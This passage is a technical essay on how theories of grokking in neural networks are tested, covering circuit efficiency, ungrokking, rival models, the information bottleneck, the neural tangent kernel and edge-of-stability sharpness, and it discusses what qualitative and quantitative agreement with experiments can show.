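Varma and colleagues ran their main tests on one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 113. Their other predictions follow from one about efficiency, meaning how small a parameter norm a network needs to produce a given logit. They trained on random answers to get networks that could only memorise. To get networks that only generalised, they trained on large datasets and kept the networks in which the angle-adding method accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits. They then varied the seed, the weight decay and the amount of data. As the data grew, the memorising networks needed a larger norm for a given logit, and the generalising networks did not. Results varied widely between seeds, and some memorising networks were more efficient than generalising ones.

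Two further predictions concern "ungrokking". If a network that has grokked continues training on fewer examples than the critical size, memorising becomes more efficient and test accuracy should collapse. The collapse should be sharp around one dataset size, and the final accuracy should not depend on the strength of weight decay. The researchers trained networks on all 12,769 sums and then continued on small subsets, including seven sizes from 390 to 1,494 with ten seeds each. Test accuracy fell from high to near zero over a narrow range of sizes, and the curves for different weight decays almost coincided. The same pattern appeared on most of nine other tasks.

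Researchers already knew that networks forget old material when they train on new material, so a drop in accuracy alone was not surprising. However, forgetting usually involves new examples, and here the experimenters only removed examples. Ordinary forgetting also gives no reason to expect the narrow threshold or the lack of any effect from weight decay.

The fourth prediction, semi-grokking, is a late rise to middling test accuracy in a network trained from scratch on a dataset near the critical size. Varma and colleagues ran ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least six of these 200 runs had clearly semi-grokked by the end, one of them with 83% test accuracy. Many others paused at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalising fully. Varma and colleagues suspect that most of the six would also have generalised fully with more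 training.

Semi-grokking is the weakest of the four predictions. As they acknowledge, the theory does not strictly imply it, since κ could be above or below 2. The theory would have survived even if all 200 runs had ended at one extreme or the other. Finding semi-grokking is therefore stronger evidence about which side of 2 κ lies on than about whether the theory is true.

One of their comparisons also fits badly with a single critical size. Networks trained from scratch on about 2,000 sums could end at a test accuracy near 0.7, while networks that had first learned all the sums reached the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000. If efficiency alone decided the outcome, the starting point should not matter. They conclude that the critical size is an oversimplified concept. Since they published the predictions and the results together, readers have to trust that the predictions came first.

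### What a silent theory should lose

When the paper came out, a reader asked Shah which rival theories could have predicted the same four results, since only that comparison should change anyone's mind. Shah replied that people with limited time and computing power work with partial hypotheses, which have consequences for only a few questions. He thought most of the rivals were like this. Theories that attribute grokking to spikes in the loss, or to large starting weights, implied nothing about efficiency or ungrokking. One that attributes it to the difficulty of finding a good internal representation implied that ungrokking should not happen, because a grokked network already has the representation. If training instead moves at random among solutions, the prediction depends on whether the network can leave the general solution after reaching it. If it can, networks should ungrok even on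 unchanged data, which Shah said had not happened in his team's long runs.

The reader answered that a theory with nothing to say about a phenomenon in its own field ought to pay for it. Some invented numbers show how much. Suppose that circuit efficiency gives a sharp collapse in test accuracy a probability of 0.8. A silent theory gives it no probability of its own, so someone who accepts that theory has to fall back on whatever they would have expected anyway. Starting from even odds, the result shifts them as follows:

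| The rival theory | Probability of the result | Odds for circuit efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| All but excludes the collapse | 0.02 | 40 to 1 |
| Is silent, and the collapse is surprising | 0.20 | 4 to 1 |
| Is silent, and people expected the collapse anyway | 0.70 | 1.1 to 1 |

So a theory that makes no prediction should lose some credibility when the result is surprising and almost none when it is not. If accuracy had not collapsed, the second row would have given odds of 4 to 1 against circuit efficiency (0.8 to 0.2), and the theory that made no prediction would have gained support without any risk of being wrong. Multiplying the odds for all four predictions would also be a mistake, because the two about ungrokking rest on the same kind of run and so are not independent.

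The calculation also assumes that the theories exclude each other, but some are compatible. Varma and colleagues suggest that large starting weights may cause grokking on image tasks by slowing down the general solution. If so, the theory about starting weights would explain the third ingredient in their own theory. Shah also has a stake in his judgments of the rival theories.

### Grokking without weight decay

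The model depends on weight decay, but Power and colleagues' million-step run used none. Varma and colleagues call this their biggest limitation and accept that their explanation is incomplete. They speculate that something else in gradient descent also favours the generalising circuit, adding to the effect of weight decay. This would explain why weakening weight decay slows grokking but does not eliminate it. However, they proposed this to fit results they already knew, so those results are poor evidence for it.

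The effect of weight decay on grokking depends on the set-up. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), which used arithmetic on a 31-hour clock and the Adam optimiser, every run with moderate weight decay grokked within 15,000 passes through the data, and none of the five runs without it did. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports that networks of about 12,000 weights grokked in 20% of runs without weight decay, 90% at a strength of 0.1 and none at 1.0. A run that does not grok within its training budget might still do so with more training.

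Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, traced many of the failures to the limited precision with which computers store numbers. After a network has fitted its training data, gradient descent keeps scaling up the logits. On the three-hour clock, once the right answer's logit leads both wrong ones by 18, standard arithmetic rounds away the wrong answers' contribution. The computed loss is then exactly zero, the right answer's logit no longer contributes any gradient, and learning stalls. Their networks stopped improving when this rounding began, which happened later with more precise arithmetic. When they replaced the exponential in the probability formula with a function that grows more slowly, networks grokked on three standard tasks without weight decay, while the weight norm rose. When they removed the part of each update that only scales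 the weights, networks generalised with no delay.

These are severe tests, because nothing in circuit efficiency suggests that arithmetic precision should matter. They show that grokking does not require a falling norm, and they give weight decay a different role, that of limiting the scaling. They do not explain why the network moves towards the general solution once scaling no longer interferes. Varma and colleagues' conjecture about a second tendency could explain this, and it has more support now than when they made it.

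Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, go further and say that their experiments refute the accounts based on weight decay, but the evidence is weaker than that. They trained networks to imitate the output probabilities of another network that had already grokked addition with a different modulus. These students generalised without weight decay, while their weight norms rose, and from 20% of the sums, which Singh and colleagues place below the critical size. However, the teacher's probabilities carry information that the bare answers do not, so the amount of data is not comparable. Varma and colleagues also looked for semi-grokking at 12 to 16% of the sums, a range they considered slightly above the critical size, and some of their runs took millions of passes. At 20%, Singh and colleagues' networks without a teacher may have needed more than the 30,000 passes they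 were given.

In a preprint, *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) intervened more directly by rescaling the weights after every step to keep the total norm fixed. The networks grokked at every norm within the main range tested, but the time they took varied about 19-fold and was much longer at higher norms. This counts against any theory that requires the norm to fall to a particular value. It is consistent with circuit efficiency, because at a fixed total norm a network can still lower its loss by moving norm from an inefficient circuit to an efficient one.

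### Rival models

Some recent models still rely mainly on weight decay but do not involve circuits. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) includes one small enough to follow by hand. A network with two weights computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, starts at *w*₁ = −1 and *w*₂ = 1, and trains on the single example 1 + 1 = 2. The loss has the same slope with respect to both weights, so both rise by 1, to 0 and 2. The network now gets the example right but would answer 8 to 3 + 4. Any pair of weights that add up to 2 fits the example equally well, and weight decay slowly moves the network along these pairs towards the one with the smallest norm, close to 1 and 1, where the network can add. The training loss becomes very low after about ten steps, and the test loss after a few hundred.

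The same network can be made to ungrok on paper. If both weights start at 1 and training continues on 1 + 0 = 1 alone, the second weight no longer affects the loss, so weight decay shrinks it to zero and the network answers 3 to 3 + 4. The strength of the decay changes how long this takes but hardly changes where it ends. Two of Varma and colleagues' novel results, the collapse and the weak effect of decay strength on where it ends, therefore follow in outline from norm minimisation, without any competition between circuits. The example does not explain the sharp threshold or the difference in efficiency between memorising and generalising networks, so those two findings are better evidence for circuits.

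Other models of this family predict when grokking occurs. Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, derives a delay inversely proportional to the product of the learning rate and the weight decay, and finds that scaling in modular addition. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) derives the same scaling in a different way and recovers it across an 84 by 90 grid of learning rates and weight decays. Because both theories imply this scaling, confirming it does not distinguish between them.

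In other accounts, grokking needs no weight decay. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) summarises one that attributes the delay to a switch from "lazy" training, where the network fits the data using the features it started with, to a slower phase in which it learns new ones. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, solve a case with a similar separation between fast and slow learning. Each of their examples contains one faint feature that always indicates the answer and many random features that never do. The network quickly gets most training answers right using the random features. When there are fewer random features than examples, they cannot fit the data exactly, and the remaining training error keeps strengthening the faint feature until the network generalises. Varma and colleagues assign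 this role to weight decay, but in this model too much weight decay prevents grokking. With 400 examples, 360 random features and a signal of 0.01, Gning and Dohmatob's theory correctly predicts that a weight decay of 0.001 stops it.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, made a novel prediction. They timed small transformers memorising random answers and learning division, and found that consistent grokking begins at roughly the network size where memorising becomes the faster of the two. Extrapolating from clocks with up to 139 hours, they inferred that beyond about 168 hours no network of any size would grok on every seed. At 197 and 199 hours, none of the sizes they tried grokked on every seed. The prediction was less risky than it looks, because a larger clock means more training data, and Power and colleagues had already reported that the delay shrinks with plenty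 of data. Song and Ye gave a specific figure of 168 hours but do not claim that it is an exact boundary.

Longer training produced the result that is hardest to reconcile with the extended version of circuit efficiency. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) continued two standard experiments, on handwritten digits and on modular addition, far past the point where the networks had grokked. Without weight decay, test accuracy on the original dataset eventually collapsed while training accuracy stayed perfect. In the digit network, weight decay made the drop smaller. They note that the theory does not predict this because it assumes weight decay. Read strictly, then, it does not cover training without weight decay. But Varma and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent has a second tendency that favours the generalising circuit even without weight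 decay. If they are right, the collapse should not happen unless something else overpowers that tendency.

No account yet covers all these cases, as *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* notes. There is still good evidence that circuit efficiency explains why a network trained with weight decay generalises with enough data and stops generalising when an experimenter takes that data away. But it explains the delay in at best one of several cases.

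### A prediction that failed

The information bottleneck theory of deep learning had a similar appeal but did worse when others tested it. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby claimed that training has two phases. The network's layers first gain information about the right answers, then lose information about the inputs during a much longer phase called compression. They claimed that random noise in the training steps causes compression, and that compression leads to good performance on new data. Their main evidence came from small networks whose units used the tanh function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. To estimate information, they sorted each unit's output into 30 bins.

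This measurement can show compression for a reason unrelated to the theory. Suppose a tanh unit receives one of four equally likely inputs, −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1. With a weight of 1, its outputs are about −0.76, −0.46, 0.46 and 0.76, which fall into four different bins, so the bin carries 2 bits of information about the input. Weights often grow during training. With a weight of 10, all four outputs lie within 0.0001 of −1 or 1, so they occupy two bins and the measured information falls to 1 bit. Another common unit, ReLU, outputs zero for negative numbers and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its outputs are 0, 0, 0.5 and 1 with the small weight and 0, 0, 5 and 10 with the large one. If the bins are fine enough to separate these values, the measured information is 1.5 bits in both cases.

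If compression is a general feature of learning, it should appear with other units too. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, repeated the experiments with ReLU and linear units and found no compression phase, although these networks could still generalise well. They also trained tanh networks on the whole dataset at every step, which removes the random noise, and these compressed much as before. The prediction about other units therefore failed, as did the claims that noise causes compression and that compression is linked to generalisation. By Mayo's standard, the original experiments were not a severe test, because tanh units and fixed bins would have produced a compression phase even if the theory were false.

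Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby objected that their critics had estimated information badly, and other researchers later reported compression in some ReLU networks using different estimators. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld et al., 2019) then showed that in networks without internal randomness, the true information is typically either constant or infinite during training, so it cannot fall. The binned estimates had measured how tightly the network's internal responses to different inputs cluster together.

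## Matching the trend and matching the numbers

Varma and colleagues correctly predicted that test accuracy would collapse below some dataset size, but their theory didn't predict that size. Researchers likewise judged the information bottleneck theory by whether a compression phase appeared at all. A model can correctly predict what happens but be badly wrong about how much or how fast, and people disagree about whether that matters.

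### Five grades of agreement

A model of the grokking delay could agree with experiments at any of these grades:

| Grade | What the model gets right | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Which way a quantity moves | Stronger weight decay shortens the delay |
| Ordering | Which of several effects is larger | Doubling the data shortens it more than doubling the weight decay |
| Shape | The kind of curve | The delay follows a power law in the weight decay |
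| Exponent | How steep the curve is | Doubling the weight decay halves the delay |
| Values | The measured numbers, with no free parameters | The delay at this setting is 3,000 steps |

A model agrees qualitatively with experiment if it matches the direction, ordering or shape of the results, and quantitatively if it matches exponents or values. In a power law such as *cn*^−α, the exponent α sets the steepness and *c* sets the height. A researcher who fits *c* to the data can still claim to have predicted the exponent, but not the values. Very few models of training predict values without fitting anything to the data. The theory of central flows, which concerns how gradient descent limits sharpness, comes close.

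Suppose two models both predict that loss falls as a power of the number of training examples, with an exponent of 0.05 in one and 0.10 in the other. Their builders set the constant *c* in each model so that it predicts a loss of 3.00 at a million examples.

| Training examples | Loss, exponent 0.05 | Loss, exponent 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 million | 2.90 | 2.80 |
| 1 billion | 2.12 | 1.50 |

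The models agree on the direction and shape of the trend, and they rank any set of dataset sizes in the same order. With 1,000 times the data, though, the loss falls by a factor of about 1.4 in the model with the smaller exponent and about 2.0 in the other. Halving the loss would take about a million times the data in the first model, so someone deciding whether to collect more data needs to know which is right. Doubling the data would barely help them find out, because the predictions would differ by only 0.1, and scatter between seeds could hide that.

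The grades are not strictly ordered. Both models are exactly right at a million examples, even though at least one of them has the wrong exponent. A single correct value is therefore poor evidence that a model's whole curve is right.

### Why a direction is a weak test

The psychologist Paul Meehl argued in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967) that better measurement makes theories in psychology easier to confirm and theories in physics harder to confirm. Psychologists usually predicted only that one group would score higher than another. Meehl thought that two groups almost never score exactly the same, because nearly everything about people is at least slightly related to everything else. He and David Lykken had data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high school seniors, covering 45 variables such as birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking. Of the pairs of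 variables, 91% had a statistically significant association.

If some difference always exists, a precise enough study will find it. Meehl then imagined drawing theories from one urn and experiments from another and pairing them at random, so that the theories had no merit. The true difference would still point in the "predicted" direction half the time. More precise studies would detect more of these differences, so the success rate of worthless theories would rise towards one half as measurement improved. In physics, a theory typically predicts a value. Better measurement narrows the range of results compatible with that value, so a worthless theory's chance of surviving falls towards zero.

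An example with invented numbers shows both effects. Suppose the true effect of some setting on the grokking delay is a fifth of the usual scatter between seeds. One worthless theory predicts the direction of the effect by coin toss, and passes if the experiment finds a significant effect in that direction (one-sided, at the 5% level). Another predicts the size of the effect at random, anywhere up to twice the scatter in either direction, and passes if the prediction lies within the 95% margin of error of the measured effect.

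| Seeds per setting | Coin-toss direction passes | Random number passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 44% |
| 100 | 20% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 4% |

With ten seeds, a randomly chosen number passes more often because the margin of error covers nearly half of the possible choices. Predicting a number is a harder test than predicting a trend only when the measurement is precise, and many experiments on grokking use fewer than ten seeds.

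Meehl granted that his argument is less convincing, though still strong, for true experiments, where the researcher assigns the treatments. Training runs are true experiments, but his premise probably holds for them too, because changing the learning rate or network width is unlikely to have exactly no effect on the delay.

However, his figure of one half assumes that both directions were equally likely beforehand. Few people would have expected that removing examples from the training set would make a network that answers every sum correctly get nearly all the test sums wrong. Predicting only the direction of an effect can be a severe test when background knowledge suggests the opposite direction. A theory also doesn't need to predict an exact number to escape the criticism. In a later paper, Meehl (1990) described weak theories as those that predict a difference without confining its size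 to a narrow range, which implies that predicting a narrow range is enough.

Meehl's standard for physics, applied strictly, would reject nearly every idealised model. He noted that with perfect measurement, any gap between the predicted and measured values refutes the theory, and a model that contains deliberately false assumptions will nearly always show some gap. Serlin and Lapsley replied with the good-enough principle in *Rationality in Psychological Research*. They argued that researchers should state before the experiment how large an error they will accept, then test whether the result lies within it. Better measurement still makes this test stricter, but it no longer rules out every approximation. The principle doesn't specify who should set the acceptable error.

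### What precision costs

The biologist Richard Levins made the classic case against always demanding precise numerical predictions in "The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology" (1966). A complete model of an ecosystem would need hundreds of equations, with more constants than anyone could measure, and nobody could interpret the solution. Levins argued that modellers of such systems have to give up some generality, realism or precision to get the other two. He preferred to give up precision and use models that show only whether a quantity rises or falls, or which way a curve bends.

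Work on grokking includes all three compromises. A formula calibrated on one kind of network and one kind of arithmetic lacks generality. An exactly solvable linear network lacks realism, and the circuit efficiency explanation lacks precision. The trade-off is not logically necessary, since Newton's theory of gravity is both general and precise. Levins was describing what people can manage when many parts interact, which is also what makes training hard to model.

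Data can easily agree with a model that makes no numerical predictions, so Levins needed another safeguard. He compared several models of the same system, each with different false assumptions, and trusted the results they shared. The philosophers Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that if all the models are false, the shared result may come from a shared mistake. Grokking is a case that supports their objection. Kim and *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* derive the same inverse scaling in different ways, but both assume weight decay, and without it their formula gives an infinite delay. Yet networks in Gning and Dohmatob's model generalise late without weight decay.

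Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argue in "Minimal Model Explanations" (2014) that some details do not belong in an explanation even when they are available. One of their examples is a simulation in which particles hop around a hexagonal grid and collide according to simple rules. Real fluids have no grid, yet the simulation reproduces how they flow on a large scale. They think the simulation explains the flow because physicists can show that most molecular details do not affect it. This standard is demanding because the modeller has to show that the omitted details are irrelevant. For neural network training, the nearest equivalent is usually to vary a detail, such as the seed or the optimiser, and check that the pattern persists.

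On their view, a minimal model must still get some numbers right. As a liquid approaches its critical temperature, the difference in density between liquid and vapour vanishes as a power law with an exponent of about 0.33. Certain magnets lose their magnetisation with the same exponent. Unlike the critical temperature, the exponent does not depend on the material, so it is part of the pattern that a minimal model should explain. The older theories of both transitions got the direction and the shape right, but they gave an exponent of 0.5 because they neglected fluctuations, which matter near the critical point.

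Whether a model should have to match a number therefore depends on whether that number changes with details the model openly leaves out. If it does, as a critical temperature does, a wrong value is only weak evidence against the explanation; otherwise, it suggests that the model lacks something important. Numbers are also needed to choose between rival models that predict the same direction, and to extrapolate. Levins's view is easier to defend for a young theory of a behaviour that its rivals cannot produce at all, and Meehl himself doubted that psychologists could solve their problem by constructing quantified theories prematurely.

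### Where circuit efficiency fails

Varma and colleagues assumed that a circuit's norm is proportional to *g*^(1/κ), where *g* is the circuit's strength. This power law can be checked against real networks. If κ is 2, quadrupling the logits should double the norm, whatever their initial size. A plot of norm against logits on logarithmic axes should be a straight line with a slope of 1/κ.

Shah has acknowledged that the law seemed to fail there, though the team had initially expected it to hold, and that their other attempts to derive numbers from the theory also failed. He said the measurement might explain the apparent failure of the law, because the memorising networks had learned random answers and may differ from the memorising part of a network that groks.

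Even the direction of the trend can be hard to see. When Varma and colleagues plotted all their generalising networks together, differences between seeds hid the tendency of networks with larger norms to have larger logits. The trend appeared only among runs with the same seed and amount of data but different weight decay.

This failure does not affect the argument for a critical dataset size, which compares the two circuits' efficiencies as the data grows and does not need a power law. The generalising circuit's share of the logits was also expected to grow steadily with the dataset, and it did. The ratio between the two circuits' logits changed over six orders of magnitude, although the method used to separate the circuits tends to overstate the generalising one. The failure matters more for the analysis of mixtures, which depends on whether κ is above or below 2. If no single κ describes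 a real circuit, that threshold has no exact meaning, but one can still ask whether each extra unit of strength adds more to the weight-decay penalty than the last.

Varma described another mismatch in an interview on the podcast AXRP. In the simple model, the general table gives the right answer to each test sum a logit of *g*, and the memorised table gives some wrong answer a logit of *m*, with *g* and *m* the same for every sum. The network therefore gets every test sum wrong until *g* exceeds *m*, when accuracy jumps from 0 to 100%. Real networks pass through intermediate accuracies because their circuits are more confident on some sums than on others.

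A small change to the model would repair the curve. If the lead of the right answer varies from sum to sum, following a bell curve with mean *g* − *m* and standard deviation 1, accuracy is 16% when the average lead is −1, 50% at 0, 84% at 1 and 98% at 2. The change adds a free parameter, the width of the bell curve, and explains only a result that was already known.

The simple model can apparently leave out the variation between sums when explaining ordinary grokking, because that variation has no bearing on why the generalising circuit wins. Varma and colleagues also said that the model was a check on their three ingredients, not a quantitative prediction of real training. But the omission matters for semi-grokking. In the model, any mixture of the two tables gets either all the test sums right or none of them (unless *g* and *m* are exactly equal), so it cannot produce the 83% accuracy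 that they found. To explain middling accuracy by a mixture of circuits, they need the variation that the model omits.

### A kernel with the wrong exponent

The neural tangent kernel is a model in which a network's output depends linearly on its weights. For example, a network that multiplies its input by two weights, both starting at 1, turns an input of 1 into an output of 1. If both weights rise by 0.01, the output becomes 1.0201, and the linear approximation gives 1.02. If both rise by 1, the output becomes 4, and the approximation gives 3. In a very wide network, each weight needs to move only slightly to fit the training data. With suitable starting weights, the approximation becomes exact as the width goes to infinity.

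Because linear models are much easier to analyse than networks, theorists have used this linear model to explain why gradient descent reaches a low training loss, why networks do well on new data, and why their error falls as a power law as the amount of data grows. Real networks may do these things for different reasons.

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared the exponents for an image network and two kernels. One kernel came from the finite network at its starting weights, and the other from an infinitely wide version. They trained all three to tell dogs from horses on growing sets of small, computer-generated pictures. In each case, test error, the share of new pictures classified wrongly, followed a power law as the training set grew.

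| | Exponent | Fall in error with 1,000 times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel of the finite network | 0.185 | 3.6-fold |
| Kernel of the infinite network | 0.213 | 4.4-fold |
| The network itself | 0.307 | 8.3-fold |

The kernels therefore get the direction and shape of the trend right but the exponent wrong. Earlier researchers had compared networks and kernels at single dataset sizes, with mixed results. Vyas and colleagues point out that which of two methods performs better can change as the dataset grows, and that whether a kernel captures "most" of a network's performance is subjective when the errors are small. Comparing exponents is fairer because it depends less on the choice of dataset size and on what counts as "most".

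The network's exponent changed with the settings. It was 0.276 for a network a quarter as wide, 0.279 for a network sixteen times as wide, 0.333 with triple the learning rate and 0.262 with a tenth of the learning rate. A theory that predicted 0.28 would be hard to fault on this evidence. The infinite kernel's exponent stayed between 0.213 and 0.219, below all of the network's values.

The mathematics of the infinite-width limit is not in doubt, and Vyas and colleagues found signs of the limit in their experiments. With the training set fixed at 4,000 images, widening the network first reduced its error and then increased it towards the kernel's. Very wide networks start to behave as the theory predicts, but they perform worse than narrower ones. The network and the kernel are equivalent when the width is much larger than the number of training examples, but in practice the width is nearly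 always much smaller.

The wrong exponent also helped to show that the model leaves out the continued learning of features. A kernel computed from the starting weights fixes which features of a picture the model can use. When Vyas and colleagues recomputed the kernel after training, it was better if the network had trained on more data. The kernel also kept improving through most of the training run. But a kernel taken from a network trained on a fixed number of pictures still had a worse exponent than the network. Vyas and colleagues studied two-class image tasks small enough for kernel methods, and they claim only that realistic settings like this exist.

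Later work explains grokking by the same departure from the kernel. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* reports that in modular addition the network's kernel keeps acquiring task-relevant structure after training accuracy peaks, and it derives the delay in generalization from how slowly this happens. A model that fails to describe the whole of training can still be a useful baseline for measuring what training adds.

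### Forecasting the grokking delay

Recent theories attempt to say how long the delay will be, and the simplest takes a few lines. Suppose that once a network has memorised its training data, the gradient is negligible and only weight decay acts. With a learning rate of η and a decay strength of λ, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, which multiplies the squared norm *V* by roughly 1 − 2ηλ. If the network generalises when *V* has fallen from its value at memorisation, *V*_mem, to some threshold *V*\*, then

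delay ≈ ln(*V*_mem/*V*\*) / (2ηλ)

In the preprint *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this formula on small transformers trained with AdamW, a standard optimiser that rescales each weight's update. The squared norm decayed exponentially, but about four times more slowly than the formula implies. AdamW's updates stay large after memorisation, which breaks the assumption behind the derivation. Plain gradient descent would come closer to satisfying that assumption, but in their one comparison it never learned the training set.

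They therefore multiplied the rate by a correction factor, which they measured and could not derive. At their main setting η is 0.001, λ is 1, *V*_mem is about 11,900 and *V*\* is about 2,500. The original formula gives a delay of about 780 steps, and the correction factor of 0.252 raises this to about 3,100. Since they set both the factor and the threshold from runs at this very setting, the second figure is a fit. The predictions are for other settings, with both constants held fixed:

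| What differs from the main setting | Runs | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate or weight decay | 26 | 17.7% |
| Also the architecture | 34 | 18.0% |
| Also the size of the clock | 46 | 23.3% |

Each row includes the runs in the row above. In the first group, the delays varied 41-fold and repeated runs at a single setting differ by around 20%, so there was little room for improvement. The errors were largest for the smallest clock, which has 53 hours, where they averaged 67%.

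By the grades above, the formula gets the exponent right and comes close on the values after its users fit two constants. Rival theories are harder to rule out, because any theory in which the delay is inversely proportional to ηλ would predict much of that 41-fold variation after a similar calibration. This theory differs by including the logarithm of the norm ratio, and the evidence for that part is weaker. When Truong and colleagues compared runs using the norm at the end of training instead of the threshold, the ratio fitted the delays poorly, with an *R*² of 0.08 (1 is a perfect fit).

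They also froze the norm at memorisation in three runs and switched off weight decay in three others. None of the six grokked, whereas all three ordinary runs did. The frozen-norm result seems to contradict *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, in which networks grokked at every fixed norm in the main range. The two results may be compatible, because grokking took much longer at high norms there, and freezing the norm just after memorisation keeps it high. Longer runs would show whether the frozen-norm networks eventually grok.

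*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) tests a similar formula with the final norm as the threshold, which means that nobody can use it until the network has already grokked. Multiplying each delay by λ and dividing by the logarithm of the norm ratio should give a constant, and on the derivation above, with the learning rate of 0.001 used here, that constant should be 500 steps. The averages over ten seeds were:

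| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Scaled delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | none |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 625 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 530 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 447 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 434 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | not calculated |

For weight decay between 0.1 and 1.0, the results lie within about 25% of 500, but they drift steadily downwards, so the formula leaves out something that varies with weight decay. Outside that range, the formula fails. It predicts that the delay should halve when weight decay rises from 1.0 to 2.0, but the three networks that grokked at 2.0 took about 44,000 steps on average, compared with 2,100 at 1.0. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* does better here because it derives an upper limit on weight decay, beyond which networks no longer generalise, with learning slowing as weight decay approaches that limit.

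Exponents fitted to experimental results differ from the derived ones. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) trained small networks without attention under 384 combinations of settings and fitted a power law to the 297 runs that grokked. The time to grok was inversely proportional to the learning rate to the power 0.50 and to weight decay to the power 0.64. In the derived formulas, both exponents are 1. Under the fitted law, doubling the weight decay would cut the time by a factor of about 1.6 instead of 2.

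Part of the conflict may arise because Kataria timed the whole run up to good test accuracy, including memorisation, while the derived formulas cover only the delay after memorisation. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cuts the total time from 12,700 steps to 2,100, an exponent of about 0.8, but cuts the delay alone from roughly 12,100 to 1,000, an exponent of about 1.1. Leaving out runs that had not grokked after 150,000 steps would also flatten Kataria's curve, because it removes the longest times, mostly at weak decay. Neither effect necessarily explains the whole difference, but Kataria's exponent of 0.64 for total time does not refute the derived exponent of 1 for the delay.

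Song and Ye's theory of how large a network must be to grok shows why a numerical prediction should also have to beat a simple fit. They varied the weight decay over seven values, but only 19 of their 42 combinations gave both a predicted and an observed size. In those 19, adding the theory's prediction to a formula based only on clock size and weight decay did not improve the formula. The theory ranked all six cases correctly by size at a weight decay of 0.3, but they acknowledge that this does not show that it works at the other values.

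The amount of training data affects the wait more than any of these settings do, but the numerical theories explain its effect least well. In Kataria's fit, the wait is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the amount of data, so cutting the training set from 30% to 29% of the table should lengthen the wait by about 7%. Power and colleagues measured a much larger increase, 40 to 50%, for transformers on a different operation. In both cases, less data means a longer wait, but a power law probably has the wrong shape once data is scarce. Varma and colleagues listed the steepness of this rise among the puzzles their theory did not solve. The formula that Truong and colleagues tested has no separate term for the amount of data, which can affect the wait only through the norms.

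## How gradient descent limits sharpness, a case of close numerical agreement

Theorists have predicted how gradient descent limits sharpness more accurately than they have predicted the grokking delay. If the network's weights move from their current values in a given direction, the loss traces a curve. The curvature (second derivative) is high where that curve bends up steeply, like a narrow valley. Sharpness is the largest curvature in any direction, which is the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.

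### A ceiling at 2 divided by the learning rate

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tracked the sharpness throughout training. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes every step from the entire training set. Practitioners almost always use mini-batches instead, which are small random samples of the data.

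The main example was a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units, which learned to classify 5,000 small photographs from the standard CIFAR-10 collection. Its sharpness kept rising until it reached 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovered at or just above that value for the rest of training. From that point the loss went up and down over short stretches but kept falling in the long run. The rise in sharpness was named progressive sharpening, and the regime that followed was named the edge of stability.

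Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found the same pattern in eleven networks with different architectures and units, each trained with two loss functions: mean squared error and cross-entropy (the loss in the three-hour clock example). It also appeared in three standard image networks trained on all of CIFAR-10, in a transformer trained on text, and in networks trained on synthetic data. With cross-entropy, the sharpness usually dropped again near the end of training. They credit Stanisław Jastrzębski and colleagues with conjecturing the pattern in 2020, based on mini-batch experiments.

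The number 2/η comes from a loss with a single weight. Let *x* be the weight's distance from its best value and let the loss be ½*Sx*², where *S* is the curvature. The slope is *Sx*, so a step of gradient descent subtracts η*Sx*, and the new distance is (1 − η*S*)*x*. The distance shrinks only if 1 − η*S* lies between −1 and 1, which requires *S* to be below 2/η. For a learning rate η of 0.02, the threshold is 100.

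| Curvature | Factor per step | Size of an initial error of 1 after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.2 | 0.0000001 |
| 90 | −0.8 | 0.11 |
| 100 | −1.0 | 1 |
| 110 | −1.2 | 6.2 |

At a curvature of 110, each step overshoots the bottom of the valley and lands 20% further from it on the other side. After 50 steps, the distance from the bottom is about 9,100 times its original size.

Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, is a good test of this arithmetic. With a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold without momentum is 200. A momentum setting of 0.9 raises it to 380 in Polyak's version and lowers it to about 136 in Nesterov's. When Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained networks with both versions, the sharpness levelled off at the threshold calculated for each. It is hard to think of another reason why the plateau should move up in one version and down in the other.

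### Why the weights ought to diverge

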